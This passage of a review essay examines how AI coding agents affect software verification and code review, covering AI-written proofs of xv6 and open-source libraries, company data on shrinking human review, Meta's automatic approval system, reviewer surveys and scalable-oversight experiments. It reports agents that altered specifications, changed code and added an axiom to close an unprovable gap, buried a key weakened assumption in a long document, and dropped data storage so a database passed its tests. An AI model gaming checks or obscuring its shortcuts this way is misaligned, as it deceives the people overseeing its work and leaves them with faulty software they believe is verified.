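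The closest comparison with seL4 is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Two MIT researchers verified it using Claude-based coding agents (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly language. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code. It took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

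The 2009 proof of seL4 covered C code running on one processor core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved theorems about the compiled program, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They also accounted for several cores running at once and for power cuts at any moment, but they still assume that their model of the hardware is accurate.

Their main theorem is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in response. To prove this, they had to rule out every kernel bug that could cause other output, including memory errors and collisions between cores. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, so a system that froze every time would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked that output does appear by running xv6 and looking at the screen. They also didn't prove that one program can't spy on another.

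The researchers didn't need to read the proofs, but they had to supervise the agents closely. Their instructions were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at proving things once the goal was clear, but they struggled to invent the concepts that keep a large proof manageable. Some changed a specification to make the proof easier. One couldn't prove that a routine was correct because of a bug it hadn't spotted, so it altered the code and added an axiom to cover the gap.

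The most worrying episode came near the end, when the researchers discovered that a theorem meant to show that files survive a crash didn't show this. It assumed that the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a design document, as one of many bullet points among low-level details, but the researchers hadn't read the whole document. They found out only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished. They didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, but the few lines that mattered were still in a body of text too long for them to read in the time they had.

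Proofs are much easier to update after a code change than a human reader's conclusions are. Whenever the researchers changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. A person who has read the old version has to work out which of their conclusions still hold.

At 240 lines of proof per line of code, Linux would need nearly 8 billion lines of proof. This is a rough estimate, because the ratio can't be assumed to hold for larger systems. De Moura reports that independent checking, as currently done, doesn't scale to proofs of more than a billion lines.

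### Proofs for programs without a full specification

Most programs have no specification as complete as seL4's. One alternative is to prove a modest property that nearly everyone wants. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem. All the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes.

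According to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the tests were converted automatically into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

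EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), explains that the guarantee covers 239 entry points in the code, on a modelled computer, and rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. It does not establish that the 123 libraries are correct. A proof like this could have exposed Heartbleed, in which the server copied memory beyond the end of a message, provided that a test had reached the heartbeat code and the model had counted such a copy as an error. It would not expose a reporting routine that cuts a 64-bit advertising ID down to 32 bits, because the routine gives the wrong answer without causing any of these errors.

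Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls mistakes of that sort logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. But finding some logic bugs doesn't prove that none remain, and nobody can prove that a program obeys a rule until someone has written the rule down.

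Some software has a short specification that covers everything important. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left its input unchanged would also meet this requirement, so a customer has to ask for smaller files too. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed every test because none checked that the data was stored.

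AI-written proofs can miss serious errors in security software, even though such software often has detailed published standards. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on a collection of security programs that coding agents wrote and verified. One component, which encodes data for a new type of encryption, was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. In another, a routine for producing encryption keys had two things in the wrong order but passed every proof requirement. In both cases, the specification did not require the correct behaviour, so the checker could not detect the error.

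Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the errors in the security software and the empty crash theorem for xv6 support it. The statement of a mathematical theorem may have been settled for more than a century. For Google's advertising system, deciding what to prove would mean writing down what advertisers, accountants and regulators expect of thousands of features, and doing so again whenever those expectations change.

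Writing a specification is useful even if it later becomes false. To prove that a routine with a 32-bit ID is correct, somebody has to state that IDs will never outgrow 32 bits. That statement would have been true for years, and once it became false, Google's engineers could have searched for it instead of tracing every use of an ID.

### What one case can establish

The Heartbleed bug passed expert review, which shows that an expert's approval doesn't guarantee that even a short change is safe. People can still vouch for something too long to read if a machine has checked it, as with the correctness proof of the seL4 kernel.

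Neither case shows how often review or proof succeeds. OpenSSL's reviewers may have caught hundreds of missing checks, but defects stopped in review get little publicity. Published proofs, in contrast, overrepresent successes, because researchers publish the proofs they finish and start with programs that look manageable. The xv6 kernel is small enough to teach in a university course, and the 123 libraries came with tests that a machine could turn into specifications. To estimate how often proofs of ordinary commercial software would succeed, researchers would have to choose the programs before knowing the outcomes and count the failures too.

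## Company and repository data: what happened to review when AI began writing the code

Very little commercial software comes with a proof, so companies still rely mainly on review, and AI has given their reviewers far more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this change at one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the developers didn't use AI at the start of that period, but by the end it was writing most of their code.

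### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company, which He and colleagues don't name, sells online software that businesses use to support their customers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave several hundred engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity as the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for two AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them. By April 2026, it was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

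Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused the whole increase, since everyone was also under pressure to meet the target. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues relied on the fact that developers started using it at different times and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never did.

Suppose one developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while a colleague who doesn't use AI goes from 20 to 24. The colleague's 20% increase is used to estimate how much the first developer's output would have risen without AI. The first developer's output rose 50%, and 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase. He and colleagues in effect averaged many such comparisons, aligning developers by the month each started using AI. The method assumes that AI users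 would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output wasn't rising faster than their colleagues' before they started, which supports the assumption, but some may have changed other habits in the same month.

The main estimate is that output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level with sustained use. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. AI probably raised output, but it is unknown how much of the doubling it caused.

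The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target just by cutting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers therefore had more changes to read, and the typical change was longer.

### What happened to human review

The company also had more developers by the end, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. He and colleagues counted a human review as substantive if it included a written comment, and as a silent approval if it didn't. The last two columns below convert their percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests the company had before the increase.

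| Pull requests | Share before | Share by the end | Number before | Number by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| With a substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

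Comments are a poor measure of understanding. A reviewer can comment on a variable name without following the code, or read every line carefully and find nothing to add. AI reviewers may also have raised the obvious points first, such as unclear names, leaving people less to add. So the fall in substantive review from 39% to 21% probably exaggerates the loss of careful reading. The fall in the share of changes with any human review, from 89% to 68%, is stronger evidence that people are reviewing less, although someone may have read a change without leaving a record.

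The amount of code makes it unlikely that reviewers were reading everything carefully. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, a colleague would need 35 hours to read the first amount and 83 hours to read the second. Fagan's limit of four hours a day allows about 73 hours a month. If every developer had reviewed code up to that limit, they could have read all of one another's work at his rate in early 2025, but not in April 2026. Many of the lines probably didn't need such slow reading.

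Waiting times also suggest that the company coped by giving fewer changes a substantive review. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with such a review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive review. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

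He and colleagues can't show that the coding tools caused this shift in review. All the developers got AI review at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. The review figures are before-and-after trends at a single company, and they are weaker evidence about causes than the output figures.

### Why flat reverts are only partly reassuring

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study, even though the company was merging far more code with much less human review. This is reassuring, because reverts should have risen if people had previously been stopping many obviously broken changes and the AI reviewers were now letting them through.

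He and colleagues also checked how often the author of a change opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. This was 5.3 percentage points more likely after an AI-authored change than after other changes, but the author was also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature there. People who use AI seem to be busier in general, without spending a noticeably larger share of their effort on repairs.

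These checks could easily miss a moderate decline in quality. In Sadowski and colleagues' survey of Google engineers, about 5% said review comments had found a bug in their recent change. If the same was true at this company when 39% of pull requests had a written comment, cutting that share to 21% would let an extra bug through in about 2% of changes, even if AI reviewers caught none of them. Only some of those bugs would be serious enough for someone to revert the change, so the effect on reverts could be too small to see.

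Programmers also often fix a defect by adding code, sometimes years later. The Heartbleed fix, for example, would have counted here as an ordinary bug fix, not a revert. The share of AI-authored changes at He and colleagues' company rose most steeply after November 2025, and the records stop in April 2026, so most of the AI-authored code had less than six months to fail.

One figure points the other way. By April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by an estimated 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. AI may have helped developers clear a backlog of old bugs, or it may have created new ones. The company's bug reports might have shown which, but He and colleagues didn't have them. They also classified the changes by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which could explain part of the difference.

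A company's overall revert rate can also stay flat while one of its coding agents produces work that needs much closer review than the others'. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five agents after it was merged. The odds that somebody later reverted a change ranged from half the common baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times that baseline for the worst.

### Longer reviews at hundreds of firms

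One company with an ambitious target and unlimited AI tools may not be typical. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied firms that use Jellyfish, a service for monitoring engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times, much as He and colleagues compared developers. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

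Woodruff reports these effects of adopting coding agents from the November version:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Finished tasks | +14% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Labour spent on coding | −23% |
| Labour spent on review | +43% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

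Chen and Stratton conclude that review became a bottleneck. Firms wrote much more code but finished only slightly more tasks, and changes spent much longer in review. Reviewers also asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

The paper by He and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Reviewers at the typical firm commented more on each change, and people still did most of the reviewing, although 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools. If review labour rose by 43% and lines of code by 44%, reviewers spent about as much effort per line as before. Woodruff, a software blogger, had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

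Both sets of results may be right, because the amounts of extra code were so different. A firm with 36% more pull requests can cope by moving people from coding to review, but that is much harder when the number triples. Firms that pay for a monitoring service are also probably more disciplined than most, as Woodruff suggests, and this could matter too. And human review could still have collapsed at some of the 655 firms, even though comments increased on average.

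Some of Chen and Stratton's own evidence suggests that review isn't always what limits output. Firms also saw no significant increase in completed tasks with the earlier generation of AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, yet Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to review only in the case of agents. Review capacity wasn't fixed either, since firms increased the labour they put into it by 43%. The August estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks after firms adopted agents, but the central estimate in November was almost 14%. The November estimate, which uses newer data and a different set of firms, suggests that review limits output a little less than it seemed to in August.

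In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together increased commits, or saved changes to code, by 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Slow review could explain part of that gap, but so could the time it takes to decide what to build, or code that was never worth releasing.

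The flat bug reports at Chen and Stratton's firms are encouraging, but users report only what they notice, and Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages. Data from another analytics company, Faros AI, are less favourable. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros data on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. That is about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, but customers are affected by the total number of bugs, which rose. The teams may also have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

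Chen and Stratton's simulations give firms a strong reason to speed up review. In their model, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review accelerates as much as coding does. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but managers don't need to believe the exact numbers to want faster approvals. Firms could speed up review through better tests and smaller changes or by lowering the standard for approval, and no one can tell from data on waiting times which they did.

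### Meta lets low-risk changes skip human review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines in the average change made by a person rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

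The company's response was RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a person and sends the rest to human reviewers. A change written by a coding agent normally has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code altogether, including open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting law. They also exclude automated tools without a good record.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble. Depending on the tool's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes qualify.
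3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must classify every part of the change as a safe kind, such as removing unused code, and give a confidence of at least eight out of ten.

A change that passes waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. The default rules for human authors are stricter, and only the safest 5% of their changes qualify. Some of those merge immediately and get a human review later, while others never get one. Simple mechanical changes, such as replacing one function name with another everywhere, can skip even the AI reviewer if people have approved the program that makes them.

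By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that these changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

But RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the statistical model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would contain the other 40% of incident-causing changes. Unflagged changes would therefore cause incidents at about 7% of the rate of flagged ones, (40/90)/(60/10), even if the AI reviewer added nothing. The fixed rules and the exclusion of unreliable tools would widen the gap. As Adams and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if people had reviewed the same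 changes.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper gives incident and revert rates only for the whole rollout, so readers can't tell whether the additional changes were as safe as the first ones. It also states that automatic review cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true, since a 100% cut would bring the time to zero.

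Even with these gaps, RADAR is the clearest case of a company deciding in advance which changes least need human attention. Most changes to a large codebase are routine, and a specialist who reads a thousand removals of unused code has less time for a change to the payment system. The danger is that some changes only look routine. For example, widening an advertising ID is a small edit, but neither a risk score nor an AI reviewer that reads the diff would necessarily catch its conflict with a 32-bit reporting routine elsewhere.

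### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Open-source projects' records are public. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI, and 16% had been reviewed with some human participation.

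This looks like a collapse of oversight until one compares it with how the same projects treat people's work. Duma and colleagues could do that for the projects in which their data included both kinds of pull request:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |

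People took part in reviewing agents' work almost exactly as often as they did for human authors. In the remaining projects, 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. So the 61% figure mostly reflects which projects the agents worked on. Many open-source projects never reviewed much code, as Imtiaz and Williams found for published packages.

Of the comments that people made on agent-written pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A person who gives such an instruction may have studied the code closely, or may only have seen that a test failed.

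The 61% also depends on what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues had no reliable way to detect silent approvals, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. But they counted a comment consisting only of "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as a human review. Under this rule, about 21% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company would have had a human review, instead of 68%. On GitHub, the person who asked an agent for a change may also have read the result before merging it, without leaving a trace in the record. The figures also don't separate merged pull requests from abandoned ones, so some of the unreviewed code may never have gone into any software.

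### Failing oversight or a sensible reallocation?

Letting people skip some changes makes sense if they skip the ones in which they would have found the least. Most reviews find no bugs, so there is plenty of room to do this. But a lower rate of human review doesn't by itself show that a company has chosen the right changes to skip. If it has, people should be spending more of their time on risky changes and less on routine ones. Meta designed RADAR to produce that pattern, but Adams and colleagues don't report whether human reviewers now examine risky changes more thoroughly. The study by He and colleagues doesn't measure risk, so the third of pull requests that nobody reviewed at their company could have been the safest third or just the ones that arrived when people were busy.

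There is also no good evidence that oversight is failing. Nobody has found a jump in reverts, and bug reports stayed flat at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. If AI code had been breaking software on a large scale, some of these measures would probably have changed. They are much less informative about security flaws and other defects that cause no trouble until somebody exploits them, which reviewers were already bad at finding.

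The data show that some companies rely much less on human reading than they did two years ago, and that nothing has gone obviously wrong in the first months. A company could learn far more by paying specialists to slowly read a random sample of the changes that only AI had approved. If 2% of those changes contained a bug that a person could have caught, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and specialists who caught half would find about ten. That would be strong evidence of a problem too small to show up in the revert rate.

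The gradual loss of people who know the code could matter more than either reverts or bug reports. In Chen and Stratton's November data, as Woodruff reports, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. They had learned it by writing it and by reviewing earlier changes to it. When AI writes a change and another AI approves it, nobody gains that knowledge. A company can rely for years on what its engineers learned before 2025, and its review figures may look healthy during that time. But the engineers will gradually leave, and the code they knew will be rewritten, until nobody knows the code in the changes that RADAR sends to a human expert.

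## Surveys and interviews: what reviewers say they can check

An approval in a company's logs doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change, so researchers have also asked reviewers directly. Newman and colleagues first held 24 interviews, mostly with the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two very large repositories. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly chosen people at the same company who had recently posted review comments. They used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished the survey. It's hard to tell which way the low response rate biases the results, because developers who were fed up with reviewing had more reason to answer, but those with the longest review queues had less time.

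### From lines to design

Of the 322 people who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI tools now catch many small problems before a person looks, and because there is too much code to read line by line. The 71% therefore includes both the improvement from AI tools and the loss of line-by-line reading.

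The survey also covered how often reviewers ran into particular problems, and whether this had changed since people began writing code with AI:

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than he or she wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
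| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Descriptions of code changes have improved, probably because AI writes them, but a good description is less useful if the author can't answer questions about the code. One interviewee said that when they asked authors why they hadn't done something another way, the answer was that the AI had done it like that and they had left it.

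When authors don't read their own changes, reviewers also lose a shortcut. Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's work less closely than a newcomer's. One interviewee said this no longer works because nobody can tell how much of the change the colleague has thought about, so every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. An expert who has to read every change that closely can check less code, even if the amount submitted stays the same.

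Several interviewees had trouble with interactions between distant parts of the system. In one case, an AI-written change fixed a problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it. Another interviewee's team often had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so nobody could know what merging one of them would do.

The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents. They complained that code authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes came back, while survey respondents said on balance that both happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest the two groups differed because the interviewees were senior people with unusually heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly. Their complaints may not be typical, but they come from the people who do the most reviewing.

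When respondents picked the two most helpful changes their teams had made, 27% chose having authors review their own work before submitting it, 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent, and 19% chose writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase. Among ways of managing their own attention, they rated three about equally highly: concentrating on selected parts of a change, setting aside more time, and reviewing a smaller part of the codebase. Thirty percent had done the last of these. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether any of these practices led reviewers to find more defects.

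### Do AI reviewers lighten the load?

At the company, 93% of respondents had seen an AI bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI in their own reviewing. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't.

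This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because people with too much to review have the strongest reason to try it. Several interviewees said they had turned to AI because of the volume. Suppose one reviewer gets 10 changes a week and spends half an hour on each, or five hours in total. Another gets 30, which would take 15 hours at the same pace, and uses AI to cut the time per change to 20 minutes. The second reviewer saves five hours a week but still spends twice as long reviewing as the first, and will probably report more difficulty.

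Of the respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. But people can misjudge how AI affects their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. To find out how much AI review helps, the company would have to give it to a randomly chosen group of reviewers and compare their results with those of the rest.

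Of the respondents, 54% found at least half the time that AI comments had missed important issues, and 46% worried at least that often that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate. Newman and colleagues collected strategies for most of the problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

### What reviewers say they don't know

In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182, without first telling them that the study was about security. When the survey asked what issues they focused on in reviews, only nine people mentioned security. When it later asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. The second figure is probably too high, since experiments have found that reviewers miss many vulnerabilities unless they are told to look for security problems.

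When an open question asked what made security hard to check, 44 people mentioned a lack of security knowledge or training. Nine mentioned not knowing the codebase well enough, including how its components interact, and eight mentioned third-party libraries, whose code isn't in the change under review. Only six mentioned time. One respondent said that understanding a security flaw may require seeing how code interacts across the whole application, while a review shows only a small part of it. Because people answered in their own words, the counts show what came to mind first, not how common each problem is. Still, the respondents directly reported that a lack of specialist knowledge limits what reviewers can check, even when they have time to read the code.

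Seven of the 10 interviewees assumed that another team or component handled security. Front-end developers, who write the part of an application that users see, thought security should be handled in the back end, where the data is, while back-end developers thought it should be handled in the front end. If each specialist leaves a check to the other, nobody does it, and both can approve their own half in good faith. Security experts could do these checks, but only 12% of respondents said such experts reviewed their changes.

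This was in 2022, before coding agents were common. An AI reviewer may now supply some of the missing knowledge, but it is less likely to correct a mistaken belief about which team is responsible unless someone has written the responsibilities down.

### The range of opinion

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected arguments that programmers had already made in public. The number in the title refers to documents, of which 1,837 are Reddit threads and the rest are web articles. A language model labelled the claims in these documents, and the researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fit together.

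Most of the writers assume that agents produce code faster than people can review it. Some think AI reviewers, or the coding agents themselves, can take over the checking. Others fear a vicious circle in which people skim because there is too much to read, so they learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing the next change. The writers also disagree about whether fully automatic review makes code better and more secure. Some say strict review rules slow everything down, while others say this happens only when the rules cover every change instead of just the risky ones.

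Agarwal and colleagues present the result as a theory for others to test. The documents overrepresent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of them. They are useful for learning which arguments people make, but not for estimating how many people believe each one.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026), an article on the technology site VentureBeat, reports that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It's wise to be cautious about this finding because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if people believe that human reviewers can't cope.

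Although 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. If these answers are roughly right, "manual review" usually falls well short of what the imaginary expert does.

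Reviewers can manage with less understanding if they focus their effort on risky changes. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they check AI-written code more strictly when it is for a finished product than when it is internal or experimental. But in LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

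### Is AI-written code harder to review?

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that it is. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. With AI, a person can produce a change that passes all its tests without understanding it, and may not realise this. He gives four reasons for thinking that people will misjudge such code:

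- People with little skill tend to overrate themselves, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.
- People think they can explain how things work in more detail than they really can.
- Language models write code that looks right even when it's wrong.
- People trust automated systems too much and check them too little, which is known as automation bias.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they then didn't understand. Reviewers could also approve code they didn't understand before AI, but the code's human author used to understand it.

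The evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect in code review is indirect. Spinellis infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI code. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, about half of respondents with at least eight years' experience said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with 10% to 13% of those with less experience. So junior programmers may well accept more faulty code, but this could be because they read less of the code, whether or not they overrate their understanding.

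Spinellis supports the second reason with a study of everyday devices, such as sewing machines and can openers, and offers no evidence about code. Researchers could easily test whether it holds for code by asking reviewers to rate their understanding of a change, explain the change, and rate their understanding again.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. But people also write faulty code that looks fine, as Heartbleed showed. To show that AI-written code is harder to check, we would need to compare how many defects reviewers miss in it and in human-written code of similar difficulty. Spinellis doesn't provide that comparison.

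Automation bias has the best evidence. Researchers have observed it in several other fields where mistakes are dangerous, and Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, people who reported reading AI-written code less carefully were also more likely to report accepting it because it looked right, and reported finding bugs in it later more often. Because the answers are self-reported, the link could partly reflect how self-critical respondents are.

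### What reviewers do, and what they can't report

Developers report larger changes, more of them and longer waits, which matches the company records. How much they say they review is harder to confirm. The 82% in LeadDev's survey is higher than the 68% of pull requests that got any human review at He and colleagues' company, but close to the rate in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in those projects someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those with signs of it.

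Part of the difficulty is deciding who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues examined agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that in 40% of cases the only person who looked at the change was the one who had asked the agent for it. Independent review is more common for agents' work than for people's if that person counts as a reviewer, but less common if he or she counts as the author. A developer who reads an agent's output before merging it can truthfully tell a survey that a human reviewed the code.

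People's stated concerns also don't reliably predict their habits. Coding agents often ask permission to run a command or open a file, and these actions can do damage that never appears in the code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

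Reviewers can't report defects they missed and never learned about. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, all but one of the 116 respondents had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but they could count only the bugs that had been discovered. If one team misses 20 defects a year and discovers 10 of them through good monitoring, while another misses 40 and discovers five, the second team would report half as many defects despite missing twice as many. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production.

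## Experiments and benchmarks: how far AI reviewers extend a human reviewer

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether AI help makes reviewers better at finding defects, if the researchers know which defects the code contains and the participants don't.

### People with AI help, compared with experts

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. These methods are hard to test, because someone has to be able to judge the work to tell whether the supervision succeeded. In 2021 Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, and experts mark the results only at the end. The non-experts stand in for future experts supervising a system that knows more than they do. If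 they come close to the experts' standard, their method might also work on tasks where no one has enough expertise to mark the results.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a language model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialist subjects. The other used questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a five-minute limit. Code reviewers also face unfamiliar subjects and too little time.

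| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 93.5% |

In a small experiment, people using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it. Bowman and colleagues counted four people's answers for each task and left out one person per task who outscored the model without using it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which tactics worked, but someone supervising an AI system on a new problem would not have those answers.

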